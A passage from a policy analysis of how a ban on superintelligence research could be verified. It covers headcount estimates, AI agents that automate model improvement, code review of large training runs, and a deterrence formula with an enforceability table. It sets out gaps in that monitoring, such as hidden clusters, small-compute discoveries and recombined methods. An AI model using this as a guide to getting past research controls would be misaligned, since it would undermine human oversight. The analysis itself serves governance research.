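Scher and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 5,000 from the contributor lists for six leading models, which contain 2,708 names, to allow for companies such as Anthropic that do not publish comparable lists. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) gave a lower estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 for the same group. Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant to frontier development. The narrowest estimate draws on an interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model.

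A government could plausibly keep track of the jobs of 5,000 people who can build a frontier model. But an ablation takes much less skill, and many graduate students could run one. The number of people who could break a ban on small experiments is therefore probably much closer to the conference figure than to the staff figure.

AI agents further reduce the need for skilled people. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a small model that had only been pre-trained. The agents all ran Claude Opus 5.5, and each had an eight-chip server and no research advice from people. In 104 hours they raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the finished version the developer released. Their model also matched that version on tests the agents did not know about. The whole project cost about $12,000.

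Other agents have worked with even less hardware. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had twelve hours and one H100 to improve a model of the same size. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked for ten weeks and used about 2,400 chip-hours, an average of fewer than two chips at a time.

The agents in *Athanor* only reached a level that the model's developer had already reached, and they used tools built by people. These agents cannot yet replace the few hundred people at the frontier. But one person with agents can now do work that used to need a team, which leaves fewer people to interview and fewer who might report the project. Scher expects that once AI is good enough at research, a secret project will need only compute. If its agents run on private hardware, no AI company can screen their instructions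 for forbidden research.

### Checking large runs for new methods

A laboratory can make a discovery on hidden chips, but it will usually need far more chips to get the full benefit. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for relevant methods that were unknown before the ban. MIRI's list of approved methods would require the same kind of review.

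Suppose a laboratory secretly tests a new layer design on eight H100s. The design's gain in compute efficiency grows with scale like the Transformer's, from a factor of 2 at 10^22 FLOP to an expected factor of 70 at 10^26. Even with that gain, eight chips would need fourteen years to match a 10^26 FLOP run that used the old design. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could match it in about ten hours using the new design.

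The laboratory has to submit its training code before it can use the data centre. An automated reviewer compares the code with a record of the methods known when the ban began and finds no match for the layer design. Inspectors ask where the design came from. If the laboratory cannot identify any permitted research that produced it, the inspectors can refuse the run and seek a warrant, even though they never found the eight chips.

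This check would cover only a few very large runs a year at each company, rather than all research code, so people could investigate every unfamiliar method.

The record of known methods would have to cover companies' private methods as well as published ones. Otherwise a company could claim that it had invented the design before the ban. Each company could deposit a hash of its code on the first day, which would let it prove later what it already had without revealing the code to anyone. The review would also have to continue after the ban ended, or the laboratory could wait until then. The review can only support a ban on research, because if a pause permits small experiments, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic did, a new method is not evidence of a violation.

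If a university outside the agreement independently discovered the same layer design and published it a few months later, the laboratory could say it had learned the design from the paper. Inspectors would then need notes or witnesses to show that the secret experiments came first.

The review would also miss discoveries that do not look like new methods. The result of a hyperparameter sweep may appear in the code only as a different learning rate, and a scaling law only as a different model size. An ablation showing that a component is useless may leave no trace. Agents' research could be especially hard to recognise. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents combined and transferred known techniques rather than inventing anything as new as the Transformer. The agents in *Athanor* also mostly recombined known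 methods.

Scher acknowledges that the review cannot cover large clusters that inspectors do not know about. How serious this is depends on the country. Parshall calculates that completing a 10^27 FLOP training run within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and that only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that load. The US government could inspect all of them, but it would have much more trouble doing the same in a country that did not cooperate.

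Finally, some discoveries are useful without a large run. If the chips in *Athanor* were H100s running constantly at Meta's rate, the whole project used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. It produced a small model well behind the frontier. Similar work on a much stronger model could be more dangerous, and inspectors would not see it if the model and the chips were both undeclared.

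### Where a ban could be enforced

The chance of detection needed to deter an offender depends on what the offender stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, by which a rational offender cheats only if the probability of detection is less than gain / (gain + penalty). If the penalty is ten times the gain, which is close to the case of a student who would be risking prison for a paper, a 9 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter. Deterrence takes a 91 per cent chance if the gain is ten times the penalty, which is close to the case of a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage.

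The following ratings are rough judgments of how confident a verifier could be of preventing or detecting each activity, assuming that the activity is illegal and that inspectors have the powers described above.

| | A few small experiments | A programme of thousands of experiments | A frontier-scale run that uses a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared frontier company | Low to moderate | Fairly high | High |
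| University or other open institution | Moderate | Fairly high | High |
| Small secret group | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Government that hides its work | Very low | Low | Moderate |

A ban on research programmes at known companies looks enforceable, because such programmes involve many employees and a lot of compute. Universities would mostly comply because their researchers want to publish and keep their jobs. A small secret group could probably run ablations for years without anyone noticing. Scher expects such groups to make slow progress unless they find a fundamentally new approach to AI, but better AI agents could help them progress faster than that.

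If rival governments agreed to ban small experiments, they would largely have to trust each other to comply, because each could hide a few servers and researchers and neither could prove that it had not. They could more confidently verify limits on very large training runs, so an agreement would have to depend mainly on those limits.
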